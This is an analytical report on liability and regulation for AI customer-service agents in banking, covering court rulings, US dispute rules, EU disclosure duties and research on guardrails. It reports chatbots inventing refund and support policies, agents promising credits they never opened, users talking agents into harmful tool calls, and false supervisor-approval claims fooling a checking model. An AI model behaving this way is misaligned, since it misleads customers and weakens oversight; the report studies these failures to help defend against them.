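PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court denied Google this privilege because the summaries were in the system's own words and included claims that appeared in none of the sources. The court also reasoned that people harmed by false statements would have no remedy if the law treated the summaries like ordinary search results.

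Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). Even if the ruling stands, it applies to customer service only by analogy. The analogy is fairly strong, because a bank's AI agent describes the bank's own products and rules, so the bank could hardly argue that it was just passing on someone else's information.

### Whether disclaimers help

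Business Law Today advises companies to warn customers about the limitations of their AI tools, but the rulings against Google and Air Canada suggest that a warning will not help much. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. According to Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, the court replied that Google was not excused for publishing a confident, self-contained answer just because users could disprove it. Air Canada was also held liable, even though it had linked to the correct rule.

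A general notice that AI can make mistakes also conflicts with the purpose of a service agent, because the company invites customers to ask it about the rules. A specific, well-timed notice would probably carry more weight, such as telling customers before they book that a refund is certain only once the airline has confirmed it in writing. No notice can protect the company against claims from people who never used the agent. Many of the affected Instagram users had probably never contacted the support tool, and the Munich publishers had not agreed to any terms about the summaries.

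These cases come from Canada and Germany, and courts elsewhere may rule differently. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, find no reported South African case on this question, but they expect the company that deploys the chatbot to be liable. More than two years after the Moffatt decision, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) still described liability for harm caused by AI agents as an open question. Banks also have duties to their regulators, regardless of what a court decides about a chatbot's statements.

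### Vendor contracts and insurance

A customer who loses money because of an AI agent bought from a vendor will normally claim against the company they dealt with. Whether that company can recover the money from the vendor depends on their contract. Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a company paying $300,000 a year could recover at most $300,000, or $15 per customer if a fault affected 20,000 people, roughly as many as at Instagram.

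The vendor may also dispute the cause of a wrong answer, which could be the model, the vendor's software, an outdated article in the buyer's help pages, or one of the buyer's systems that skipped a check. The buyer therefore needs the right to complete records of each conversation, including the documents the agent found and the tool calls it made. It also needs notice before the vendor changes the model, since an update can make an agent worse at tasks it used to get right.

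Insurance can also cover some of the loss, but according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), insurers, courts and regulators are "sending businesses the bill" for chatbots' invented answers. A company should ask its insurer in writing whether its policies cover what an AI agent says and does, because cover for data breaches may not extend to a refund promised by mistake.

Even good insurance will not cover most service errors, because each one costs less than the deductible. If the imaginary bank's agent failed on 1,000 easy contacts a month and each failure cost $20 to fix, the bank would lose $240,000 a year, but each failure would fall far below a deductible of, say, $5,000. Insurance is useful mainly for a rare fault that affects thousands of customers at once.

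### Whether to treat an AI agent like an employee

Heaton summarises an essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company that hired people to write summaries would be liable for their errors, so it should also be liable when software writes them. Otherwise, companies could escape liability by replacing staff with software. Customers often can't tell whether they are dealing with a person or software. Cursor's system, for example, signed its emails with a person's name.

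The tribunal in Moffatt's case reached the same result without this comparison, by treating the chatbot as part of the website, no different from a static page. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes this as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

The two approaches could lead to different results when the company has been careful. An employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence at work, however well it trained them. Under the tribunal's approach, the company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care itself. A bank that could show thousands of test conversations and regular audits might avoid paying for a rare mistake, leaving the customer with the loss. The tribunal did not have to decide how much testing is enough, because it found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care.

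If the law treated an AI agent as an employee, a company might argue that it isn't liable when the agent ignores its instructions, because employers can escape liability for an employee who acted entirely outside the job. This would be a poor rule for software, since the company chose the agent, wrote its instructions and decided which systems it could use.

The comparison also offers little guidance on preventing errors. A manager can ask a representative why they made a mistake, and the representative will usually remember it next time. An AI agent may repeat the same mistake with every customer who asks the same question until somebody changes its instructions, documents or the systems around it.

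### What incident reports cannot show

Reported incidents show that a kind of failure can happen but not how often, because nobody knows how many contacts went well. The record in the AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* describes the invented policy and the reported cancellations but does not say how many emails the system answered. If ten customers received the wrong rule, the error rate would be 1% if the system had answered 1,000 emails and 0.001% if it had answered a million. Meta disclosed how many accounts strangers may have entered, but not how many locked-out owners its tool helped.

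Whether a failure becomes public depends largely on who the customers are. Cursor's customers are programmers who recognised an AI error and posted about it where other programmers would see it. A bank customer who gets a wrong answer about a fee may just pay it. Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued the claim for 15 months, which few people would do for $880. According to the AI Incident Database, the OECD's incident monitor collects cases automatically from news sources, so it misses anything journalists do not report. A rise in recorded incidents could therefore mean that agents have become worse, that more companies use them or that reporters are more interested.

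Incident reports also leave out mistakes by human representatives, which rarely make the news. Moffatt spoke to a representative on the day of the first booking, and the evidence does not show that the representative corrected the chatbot's mistake. A bank can make a fair comparison only by using its own records to count the errors its AI agent and its representatives make on the same kinds of contact.

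## Legal duties in regulated contacts

In a regulated contact, the law prescribes some of the steps, wording, deadlines or redress. An AI agent that fails to meet one of these requirements breaks the law even if the customer loses no money and gets the right result. US rules on disputed card payments, for example, cover almost every step and apply equally to people and software.

Suppose the imaginary bank is American. On Monday 2 March 2026, a customer tells its AI agent by chat that she did not make a $400 debit card payment to an electronics shop. Her case falls under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the dispute rules and their official interpretation in *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*.

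### Recognising the report

To start the procedure, the customer only has to let the bank identify her and her account and explain why she thinks something is wrong, with the date and amount if she can. She doesn't have to use the word "dispute" or mention the regulation. Some ordinary questions also start the procedure.

| What the customer writes | Does it start the dispute procedure? |
|---|---|
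| "I didn't make this $400 payment" | Yes |
| "What is this $400 payment?" | Yes, but the bank can meet its duty by sending the information in time |
| "Has my rent payment gone out?" | No, unless she also claims an error |
| "I've lost my card" | Only if she also says someone may have used it |
| "Can I have another copy of my statement for my taxes?" | No |

An agent can easily confuse the second message with the third. Even when it recognises the problem, it can give the wrong answer, for example by telling the customer to contact the shop first. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* (Sonbuchner, 2025), written by a senior examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, lists this among the common violations, along with making the customer visit a branch, file a police report or supply a notarised statement before the bank will investigate.

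A bank may require customers to report disputes to one phone number or address. If it does, it needs a reasonable procedure for directing customers who use another channel, so a chat agent that can't open disputes must at least tell them where to report one.

The rules on who bears the loss are more generous to the customer. Under the federal regulation *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a customer has given notice once she has taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, "whether or not a particular employee or agent" receives the information. If she reports a stolen card within two business days of learning it was stolen, she owes at most $50. After that, the limit is generally $500.

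The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* gives the example of a customer whose card is stolen on Monday and who finds out the same day. The thief spends $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and she reports the theft on Friday, so she owes $500. If she had told the bank's AI agent about the theft on Wednesday and it had replied only with general advice on card safety, she would have a strong case that she gave notice in time. If that case succeeded, she would owe $50 and the bank would owe $650, even though the bank's dispute log would show no report until Friday.

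An agent may also blame the customer for writing her PIN on the card, since many people would, but under the same official interpretation, negligence cannot increase what she owes.

### Checking identity

The bank can check who the customer is before it reveals account details or pays out money. But she can report the payment without her account number if something else, such as her Social Security number, identifies the account.

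An agent may wrongly treat a failed identity check as the end of the contact. If a voice agent mishears a customer's name, she may still have given the bank valid notice, so the agent should record what she reported and pass her to a representative.

Calls from relatives are also difficult. If a man calls to say that his mother is in hospital and someone is using her card, his report counts as notice that limits her liability, though the bank may ask for proof that he is acting for her. An agent told to speak only to account holders would probably turn him away.

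### Deadlines

The bank must start investigating promptly. If it can't finish within 10 business days, it can take up to 45 days for most disputes and 90 for debit card purchases, but only if it puts the disputed money back in the account in the meantime. This provisional credit also appears in the τ-Banking tasks.

| The bank must | Time allowed | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Decide, or give provisional credit | 10 business days from the report | 16 March |
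| Tell her the date and amount of the credit | 2 business days after crediting | 18 March, if it credits her on the 16th |
| Finish the investigation | 90 days from the report | 31 May |
| Correct an error it has found | 1 business day after deciding | |
| Report the result | 3 business days after finishing | |

If the account had been new, with its first deposit less than 30 days before the payment, the bank would have had 20 business days instead of 10.

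If she had phoned instead, the bank could have required her to confirm the report in writing within 10 business days. A bank must tell the customer about this requirement during the call and give the address to write to. If the agent omits this information, the bank can't withhold provisional credit because the letter is missing. If the agent tells the customer that the investigation will begin when the letter arrives, the bank breaches its duty to start promptly.

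A customer has 60 days from the date of the statement showing a payment to use the dispute procedure. Some banks wrongly conclude that a customer who misses this deadline bears the whole loss. In an example from Sonbuchner, a customer waits too long to report $1,800 of unauthorised payments. He owes only $1,300 because the caps on his liability still apply to the earlier payments, and the bank must cover the other $500. An AI agent that told him only that he was too late would deprive him of that money.

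### Investigating and giving provisional credit

A bank must treat a payment as unauthorised unless it can prove that the customer authorised it, according to *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025), a summary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. An AI agent shifts that burden of proof to the customer if it asks her to prove she was elsewhere when the payment was made and closes the case when she can't.

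The bank can't refuse the claim without a reasonable investigation. For a purchase in a shop, it must check the details it received when the payment went through, and it can ask the shop for the receipt. It may also refund her without investigating, which can be cheaper for small amounts. At the imaginary bank's $40 an hour, a half-hour investigation costs $20.

Provisional credit must include any interest the account would have earned. The bank may hold back up to $50 if it has good reason to think the payment was unauthorised and has given the customer the required disclosures. According to Sonbuchner, examiners have found banks that paid the credit late, without the interest or not at all.

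An AI agent can also fail by promising a credit without making the tool call that opens the dispute. The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) reproduces a complaint about a similar failure. A bank told a customer in a chat that it would open a dispute and pay a credit within 48 hours, but it did neither. In a second chat, the bank confirmed that no dispute existed and made the same promise, which it also broke. The customer wrote of several "agents", so the replies may have come from people rather than a chatbot.

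The agent can also promise too much. Once the bank has told a customer that a provisional credit is final, which it can do orally, it generally can't take the money back, even if the shop later refunds her too. If the agent tells her during the investigation that the $400 is hers to keep, she could argue that the bank has given up its right to reclaim it.

### Closing the dispute and keeping records

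If the bank finds that the customer made the payment herself, it must explain its findings in writing and tell her she can ask for the documents it relied on. A phone agent that only tells her the result would breach this rule.

The bank can take back the $400 in two ways. It can debit the account at once and tell her that it will honour her cheques and preauthorised payments for five business days without overdraft charges, or it can give her five business days' notice before debiting the account. Examiners often find that a bank's letters describe one method while its staff use the other. An AI agent that writes its own explanations could make the same kind of mistake, and the error could vary from customer to customer.

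The bank's duties also end if she voluntarily withdraws the report. An agent might reasonably ask whether a family member could have made the payment, then wrongly treat "maybe" as a withdrawal and close the case. This is more likely if the bank rewards its vendor for containment. Even after a real withdrawal, she can normally raise the dispute again within the original 60 days, so the agent must not reject her second report as a duplicate.

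The bank must keep evidence of compliance for at least two years. Under the official interpretation in the CFPB's *§ 1005.13 Administrative enforcement; record retention*, it doesn't have to keep a copy of every disclosure, only evidence that its procedures reasonably ensure that customers receive the disclosures. For a standard letter, a template and a mailing log might be enough. A language model writes each message from scratch, so its instructions are weaker evidence of what it told customers. A bank that uses one should keep every conversation and tool call for two years, and its vendor contract should prohibit earlier deletion.

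### If it was a credit card

A customer who says "my card" may mean a credit card, which comes under a different rule, the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*. The 60-day reporting period is the same, but she must report the error in writing to the address on her statement, or electronically if the bank has said it accepts that. The bank must acknowledge the report within 30 days and resolve it within two complete billing cycles, and within 90 days at most.

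Because the customer hasn't yet paid, she can withhold the disputed amount rather than receive provisional credit. Until the bank settles the dispute, it may not try to collect that amount or report her as late for not paying it. The bank may ask for a police report but can't refuse the claim only because she doesn't provide one.

An agent that mixes up the two rules could wrongly tell a debit card customer that nothing can happen until she reports the problem in writing. It could also let a credit card customer believe that a phone call is enough, and she might lose her billing rights when the 60 days run out. The agent should therefore look up the card type before it explains anything.

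### What regulators have said about chatbots in finance

The CFPB reported in 2023 that all ten of the largest US commercial banks used chatbots, and that about 37% of the population had used a bank's chatbot in 2022. Citing customer complaints, it warned that some chatbots recognised a dispute only if the customer used particular words. It also described "doom loops", in which a chatbot repeats unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a person. Most of these systems were simpler than today's AI agents. The report created no new obligations, but the CFPB warned that banks could be liable if their chatbots failed to comply with existing law.

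In October 2023 the CFPB went further in an advisory opinion (Federal Register, 2023) on section 1034(c) of the Consumer Financial Protection Act, which requires banks with more than $10 billion in assets to answer customers' requests for information about their accounts in a timely manner. The CFPB said a bank might breach this duty by making customers deal with a chatbot that doesn't understand them. It also said that giving the wrong amount for a monthly fee would be a breach, but that reasonable identity checks would not. In August 2024 the CFPB announced plans for a rule that would let customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but it did not propose one before the change of administration in January 2025.

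On 12 May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew 67 documents, including the advisory opinion (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, 2025). In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB said it wanted to reduce the burden on companies, was cutting back its enforcement, and did not believe anyone needed to rely on non-binding guidance. It criticised the 2023 opinion for objecting to fees on information requests when the law doesn't mention fees, but did not criticise its guidance on chatbots. The withdrawal may not be permanent, since the CFPB said it would continue its review.

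Section 1034(c) and Regulation E did not change and still apply to a bank's AI agent. According to the CFPB's notice, state attorneys general and other federal regulators can also enforce consumer finance law. Sonbuchner and Benton published their guidance for banks five months after the withdrawal. A bank that relaxed its dispute procedures because of the withdrawal would be taking a considerable risk.

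The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced in September 2025 that it would apply its existing rules to AI and did not plan to write special ones. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this approach and asked the FCA to publish practical guidance for firms by the end of 2026.

### Telling customers that they are talking to a machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that deal directly with people in the European Union to make clear that the person is dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. The rule applies whatever the system's level of risk, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin. A support system that signs its emails "Sam", as Cursor's did, would need to say that it is an AI.

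The deadline did not change, although many companies thought it might. Net Influencer (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. It postponed the stricter rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, most of them to December 2027, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. An agent that only handles disputes is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that also decides whether to raise a customer's credit limit might.

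The Omnibus did delay one part of Article 50, the duty on providers to mark synthetic output in a form that software can detect. Providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to a guide by SAIG. The European Commission consulted on draft guidelines for Article 50 in May and June, according to the law firm CMS's *EU AI Act Developments* (2026). Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

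The duty falls on the provider, but a bank that buys an agent usually writes the greeting and could remove the notice by changing the wording. The bank may overlook this if it assumes that the vendor has dealt with the duty, so it should test for the notice after every update, as it would for any other required statement.

### The right to reach a person

Spain's Law 10/2025, passed in December 2025, is one of the strictest laws on customer service. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy and telecoms. They may not rely on automated systems alone, and must let customers speak to a person on request. The law also sets a target of answering most such requests within three minutes. Companies must comply by the end of December 2026.

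EU Directive 2023/2673 gives consumers buying financial services at a distance, such as online, a right to human intervention when a company uses chatbots or similar tools to explain a product. Member states have had to apply the directive since 19 June 2026. The right applies before the customer signs a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards, so a disputed payment on an existing account would not always qualify.

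The United States has no comparable federal law. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in July 2025. It would make companies disclose when they use AI in customer service and transfer customers to a representative in the United States on request. It would also penalise companies that move call centres abroad. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

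A right to reach a person limits how much the imaginary bank can save. If 10% of customers with easy contacts asked for a representative, the bank would need staff to handle 5,000 of these contacts a month, or 500 hours of work, even if the AI agent could have resolved them all.

### Artificial voices in phone calls

In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The act restricts calls that a company makes, so it doesn't affect an AI agent that answers a customer's call, but it can apply when the agent calls the customer back. For calls to mobile phones, the company generally needs the customer's prior consent.

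Customers can sue for $500 for each unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the company broke the law knowingly. If the bank made 2,000 calls without consent, it could owe $1 million. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that federal trial courts do not have to follow the commission's interpretation of the act, so a judge could disagree with the 2024 ruling. Relying on that would be risky, because the act covers any "artificial or prerecorded voice". The simplest solution is to ask for consent during the first contact and record the answer.

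### Complaints and vulnerable customers in the UK

Under FCA rules, a complaint is any spoken or written expression of dissatisfaction, justified or not, in which the customer claims to have suffered financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. The customer doesn't need to ask to complain. Someone who writes "I've been waiting two weeks for this refund and I can't pay my rent" has probably made a complaint.

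A firm normally has eight weeks to send its final response, but for most complaints about payments it has 15 business days, or 35 in exceptional cases. The response must tell the customer about the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes free for consumers. An agent that apologises, fixes the refund and closes the chat may earn a high satisfaction score and still leave the firm in breach of the rules, because the firm must also record the complaint and send the required written response.

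The FCA's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Its guidance on vulnerability covers people whose circumstances make them especially likely to suffer harm, which can include illness, bereavement, low income and poor English. Customers often don't mention these circumstances directly. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou found that voice agents can miss distress in a caller's tone, so a UK bank using one would need another way to notice when a caller needs extra help. It would also have to check whether vulnerable customers get worse results from the agent than other customers.

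### Why an average success rate does not show compliance

The bank owes these duties to each customer, so handling other customers correctly doesn't excuse a breach. Suppose 2,000 of the imaginary bank's hard contacts each month are reports of unauthorised payments, and the law requires eight steps for each. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with errors independent of each other, would complete all eight in about 92% of cases (0.99^8). The bank would breach its duties to about 155 customers a month.

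The average also doesn't show who those customers are. Suppose 2% of the reports come from relatives of people who are ill, and the agent turns them all away but handles every other report correctly. Its success rate is 98%, but it has failed the same vulnerable group 40 times in a month. Scores that count only outcomes can be even more misleading, since most of the successful banking runs in CXBench skipped part of the required procedure.

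Under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a bank can defend itself against a customer's lawsuit by showing that the violation was an unintentional error that happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. The defence depends on the bank's procedures, not the agent's average score. A bank would struggle to use this defence if it launched the agent knowing from its own tests that the agent turned relatives away.

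### What a supervisor can ask for

Sonbuchner suggests several ways a bank can check its own dispute handling, and an examiner could ask to see the results. The bank can take a sample of refused claims and check that staff looked at all the relevant records and proved that the customer authorised the payment. It can also search its log for long investigations without provisional credit, and compare its letters with what staff do.

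These checks start from disputes the bank has recorded, so they miss any that the agent failed to identify. To find those, the bank has to search all its conversations for customers who mention a payment they don't recognise, then match the results against the dispute log. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen reports of unauthorised payments and the agent had opened a dispute for every one, the bank could be 95% confident that the agent misses fewer than about 0.1% of such reports.

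A supervisor could also ask for separate test results for each duty, including unusual cases such as a customer without an account number, and for a dated record of every change to the model and its instructions. If the dispute procedure fails only in conversations after 1 June, that record may show why. An examiner can interview employees about how they handle disputes, but an AI agent's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence, so testing it on new cases would be more informative.

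### Whether AI agents could comply better than people

Most of the violations that Federal Reserve examiners describe are mistakes by bank employees, who omit the interest, misunderstand the 60-day rule or send the wrong letter. An AI agent's instructions stay the same from one call to the next, and the bank can correct them for every customer at once. Software can check the written record of every conversation. Having people review all 100,000 contacts a month, at five minutes each, would take about 8,300 hours, more than half the time the bank spends answering them.

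A bank can get much of this advantage without replacing its representatives. It can record and transcribe their calls too, and have software search them for missed disputes. Ordinary program code can calculate deadlines, pay provisional credit and send fixed wording whether a person or an AI agent takes the report. A language model is less suited to these tasks than ordinary code because it may leave out a required sentence or change its meaning.

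An agent may be better than a tired representative at recognising a dispute. The bank can set it to treat any doubtful message as a possible dispute and have a representative check. Suppose this catches 99% of the 2,000 real reports and wrongly flags 5% of the other 98,000 contacts. The bank would miss 20 reports a month and have 4,900 false alarms to check. At three minutes each, those checks would take 245 hours and cost $9,800. The bank would have to measure how many reports its representatives miss now to judge whether the checks are worth the cost.

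## Deciding what the agent may do alone

A bank can decide separately for each kind of contact, and for each action within a contact, whether its AI agent acts alone, needs a representative's approval or only collects information. When a customer disputes a payment, for example, the agent can safely take some steps but should leave others to a person.

### Sorting contacts

The bank can sort its contacts by asking five questions.

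1. Can the bank undo the action? It can unfreeze a card in seconds, but it often can't get back money it has sent to another bank.
2. Can software check the action before it happens? Program code can confirm that a refund equals the fee the bank charged, but it can't tell whether a customer really made a payment.
3. How many rules interact? Jordan Chen's four requests at Rho-Bank depended on rules in separate documents, and the wrong order made some of them impossible.
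4. Does the law prescribe steps, wording or deadlines?
5. May the customer be vulnerable, for instance through illness, bereavement or debt?

A representative must approve any action that the bank can neither undo nor check. Where the law prescribes steps, ordinary code should carry out as many of them as possible, and a representative should make any decision that goes against the customer. If the customer may be vulnerable, the agent should immediately offer to transfer them to a person.

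| | Balance question | Address change | Disputed payment | Bereavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the bank undo it? | It changes nothing | Yes, until a card goes to the wrong address | Partly | Often not |
| Can software check it? | Yes | Mostly | Deadlines and amounts, but not who made the payment | Very little |
| Rules that interact | One or two | A few | Many | Many |
| Does the law prescribe steps? | Few | Few | Almost all of them | Several, on who may act for the estate |
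| Vulnerable customer? | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Assume so |
| Who acts | Agent alone | Agent alone, after an identity check and confirmation | Agent takes the report, code opens the dispute, a representative decides | Representative |

When someone asks for an account balance, the main risk is telling the wrong person, so the agent needs little more than an identity check. An address change carries a less obvious risk, because a fraudster may change the address and then order a new card. Code can reduce that risk by blocking new cards from being posted to an address that changed in the past 30 days.

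When a customer disputes a payment, the agent can ask what happened and offer to freeze the card. Code can then open the dispute, work out the deadlines and pay the provisional credit. A representative has to judge whether the customer made the payment herself, and should do so before the bank refuses anything.

A son may phone his mother's bank to say that she has died. He would fail an identity check meant for the account holder, and he may not yet have authority over her estate. If the bank mistakenly blocked a living customer's account, her rent and electricity payments could fail. The agent should take the son's name and number and pass him to a representative straight away.

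The son might instead begin by asking to change the address on his mother's account, which sounds routine. An agent that sorts contacts only by their opening message would miss cases like this. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) tested a system that keeps sorting as the conversation goes on. It keeps routine requests on a fast path, but moves a request to a slower path if it turns out to involve several actions, fallback instructions or conflicting rules. On the slower path, the agent may ask more questions, and a separate check comes before every change to the records.

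In retail tasks from τ²-bench, conflicts arose partway through the conversation more often than in the opening request. Chen and colleagues found that a slower path with extra checking improved results on the tasks with conflicts in all three setups they tried. Results across all tasks were mixed, so extra checking on every task would probably have been wasteful.

### Whether the saving covers the errors

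For a kind of contact that the agent could lawfully and safely handle, the bank can compare costs. It should let the agent act alone when

(agent's error rate − representative's error rate) × loss per error < cost saved per contact

At the imaginary bank, a representative's time on an address change costs $4. A disputed payment takes 18 minutes, longer than the average hard contact, and costs $12.

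| | Address change | Disputed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Representative's cost | $4 | $12 |
| AI agent's cost | $0.80 | $2 |
| Saved per contact | $3.20 | $10 |
| Extra errors by the agent | 2% | 30% |
| Loss per error | $30 | $150 |
| Expected loss from extra errors | $0.60 | $45 |
| Agent pays for itself if extra errors stay below | 10.7% | 6.7% |

The bank gains $2.60 on every address change it gives to the agent and loses $35 on every report of an unauthorised payment. With 2,000 of these reports a month, the bank would lose $70,000 a month by giving them all to the agent.

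The rule uses the difference between the agent's error rate and the representatives' error rate, so the bank needs both. Suppose reviewers find 12 errors in 300 address changes made by the agent and 6 errors in 300 made by representatives. The agent's error rate is 2 percentage points higher, but the true difference could plausibly be as high as 5 points. Even at 5 points, the expected loss is only $1.50, so the decision doesn't change.

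The loss per error is harder to estimate. It should include what the customer loses, even if she never complains. A bank that counted only its own expenses would ignore a wrongly closed dispute that nobody notices, because it costs the bank nothing in the short run. The average should also include rare, large losses. If one wrong address change in 100 let a fraudster take $5,000, the average loss would rise from $30 to about $80, and the agent would still pay for itself. If one in 20 did, the average would be about $280 and the expected loss $5.60, which is more than the agent saves.

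A bank can use this calculation only to choose between ways of working that comply with the law. It may not break the dispute rules for 1% of customers, even if that would be cheaper than employing people to follow them.

The bank can also divide the work. If the agent takes the report for $2 and a representative then spends 9 minutes on the case, at $6, the contact costs $8 instead of $12. This saves money as long as it adds errors in fewer than 2.7% of cases. That limit is much more realistic for an agent that only collects facts than 6.7% is for one that handles the whole dispute.

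### Rules that software enforces

A bank can put a program between the agent and its tools to block forbidden tool calls before they run. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The program compares each tool call the agent proposes with the rules. It takes its facts from the company's database and a log of earlier steps, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by stating that the customer has agreed. If information that a rule needs is missing, the program refuses the call.

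The researchers turned the retail, airline and telecom policies of τ²-bench into 45 rules and tested five small models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Without the program, the agents made at least 33 forbidden changes. With it they made none, which follows from the design. The open question was how much useful work the program would also block. The agents solved 72.7% of tasks without it and 68.9% when it refused calls without explanation. When refusals included the broken rule and a suggested remedy, the agents solved 70.9%, and the remaining gap from 72.7% could be due to chance.

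Larger models also seem to cope with such rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a similar program, tested with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the tests, agents that broke a rule still completed their tasks about as often once the program enforced it. With 32 agents running at once, the check typically took less than a millisecond, so customers would not notice it.

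The Lean proofs show that the program applies the rules as written. They can't show that the rules match the bank's policy, because Sankar and colleagues drafted the rules with a language model and corrected them by hand. A rule that is too strict will block honest customers. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a way to find such rules before they go live, by replaying them over recorded behaviour. A bank could run last month's correctly handled contacts through its rules and read every case they would have blocked.

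A program that checks tool calls does not check what the agent tells the customer. In the customer service and travel parts of a separate security test, attacks that did harm only through the agent's reply succeeded in 41.0% of conversations without the program and 30.2% with it. Air Canada's chatbot and Cursor's support system each gave customers a false rule, which did not require a tool call.

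### Limits, identity checks and confirmation

An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. In the same security test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change them. Users then succeeded in 5.9% of attempts to talk an agent into a harmful action, compared with 57.9% for agents without any guard. But the restricted agents completed only 12.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 53.1%, because most tasks required changing a record. In telecom, where few tasks required this, agents completed about 75% with or without the restriction. The bank can therefore withhold payment tools from the agent that answers balance questions, but not from an agent that refunds fees.

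Limits on amounts cap the damage from an agent that needs such a tool. With limits of $50 per refund and 200 refunds a day, the agent can refund at most $10,000 a day. Code has to add up each customer's refunds, or the agent could give one customer $200 in four $50 refunds. A limit won't catch a $30 refund that should have been $20, and wrong amounts were the most common violation in the Princeton tests.

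Code should also check the customer's identity and unlock their records only if the check succeeds. Of the 1,702 tool calls that the *LEANGUARD* program stopped, 268 involved something that didn't belong to the customer. The check can't detect an impostor who has stolen the right details or a fraudster coaching a real customer. It can also contain a bug, as Meta's account recovery system did.

Confirmation protects customers when an agent has misunderstood their request. Sankar and colleagues tie each confirmation to one exact action, with its amount and account, and make it valid only once, so a customer who agrees to a $40 payment has not agreed to a $400 one or to a second payment of $40. In a chat, a model would have to judge whether "ok, whatever" meant yes. A button in the bank's app that shows the amount and the recipient avoids this ambiguity. Confirmation doesn't help if the customer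 doesn't understand the consequences. Jordan Chen would have confirmed closing the Bronze account first, which would have blocked the new business account.

### A second model

Some rules depend on the conversation, such as a rule that the agent must offer insurance before booking a flight. Code that receives only the tool call can't check these rules. Kang and colleagues used a second language model to check them. It reads the whole conversation and the policy before each change to the records, then either allows the change or sends the agent a message explaining what is missing.

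They tested it on the 50 airline tasks and compared it with checks in code that were given only the details of the tool call. The table gives each agent's pass^4.

| Agent | No check | Checks in code | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The code made two of the three agents worse because it blocked many legitimate changes. This differs from the *LEANGUARD* result, but that program also had a record of earlier steps and of the customer's confirmations. How often a check in code is wrong depends largely on the information it has. When Kang and colleagues hid the conversation from the second model, none of the 104 attempts at tasks that required a change succeeded.

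Having a second model check the agent's action helped more than asking the agent to review it. On airline tasks, GPT-5.4's pass^4 rose by 12 points with the second model and by 4 with self-review. Gains on retail and telecom tasks were about one point, and the airline gains for single models are uncertain because the test had only 50 airline tasks.

The second model can also be fooled. When simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, GPT-5.4 with the second model refused consistently on 87.5% of the tasks that called for a refusal, down from 100% without the false claim. Without the second model, the figure was 75%. A bank should leave amounts, ownership and deadlines to code, and use a model only for decisions that code can't make.

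Kang and colleagues checked only changes to the records, so an agent could still promise a refund that it never paid. A bank could have the second model read every reply before the customer sees it, which would add a model call and a short delay each time. To reduce both, the bank could check only replies that mention an amount, a date or a rule, or that say the agent has done something. The last kind is easy to check, because code can look for the matching tool call.

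### When to hand over to a person

An agent should escalate whenever the customer asks for a person. It should also escalate on signs that code can detect, such as a failed tool call, a second failed identity check, or a mention of a death. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a live system that escalates when a situation falls outside its defined routines, it can't retrieve the data it needs, or its confidence in the proposed reply is low.

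Low confidence is the least dependable of these signs, because agents often rate a failed task as highly as a successful one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, worked out what an agent should do if its confidence were accurate. Let p be its chance of being right. If it acts, the expected loss is (1 − p) × loss per error. If it escalates, the bank pays for the representative's time. Acting is therefore cheaper when

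p > 1 − representative's cost / loss per error

For the imaginary bank, the threshold is about 87% for an address change (1 − 4/30) and 92% for a disputed payment (1 − 12/150). The 92% threshold allows an 8% error rate, slightly more than the 6.7% in the rule for whole kinds of contact, because the bank has already paid the agent's $2 by the middle of a conversation and escalating costs the full $12. The formula assumes that the representative is always right.

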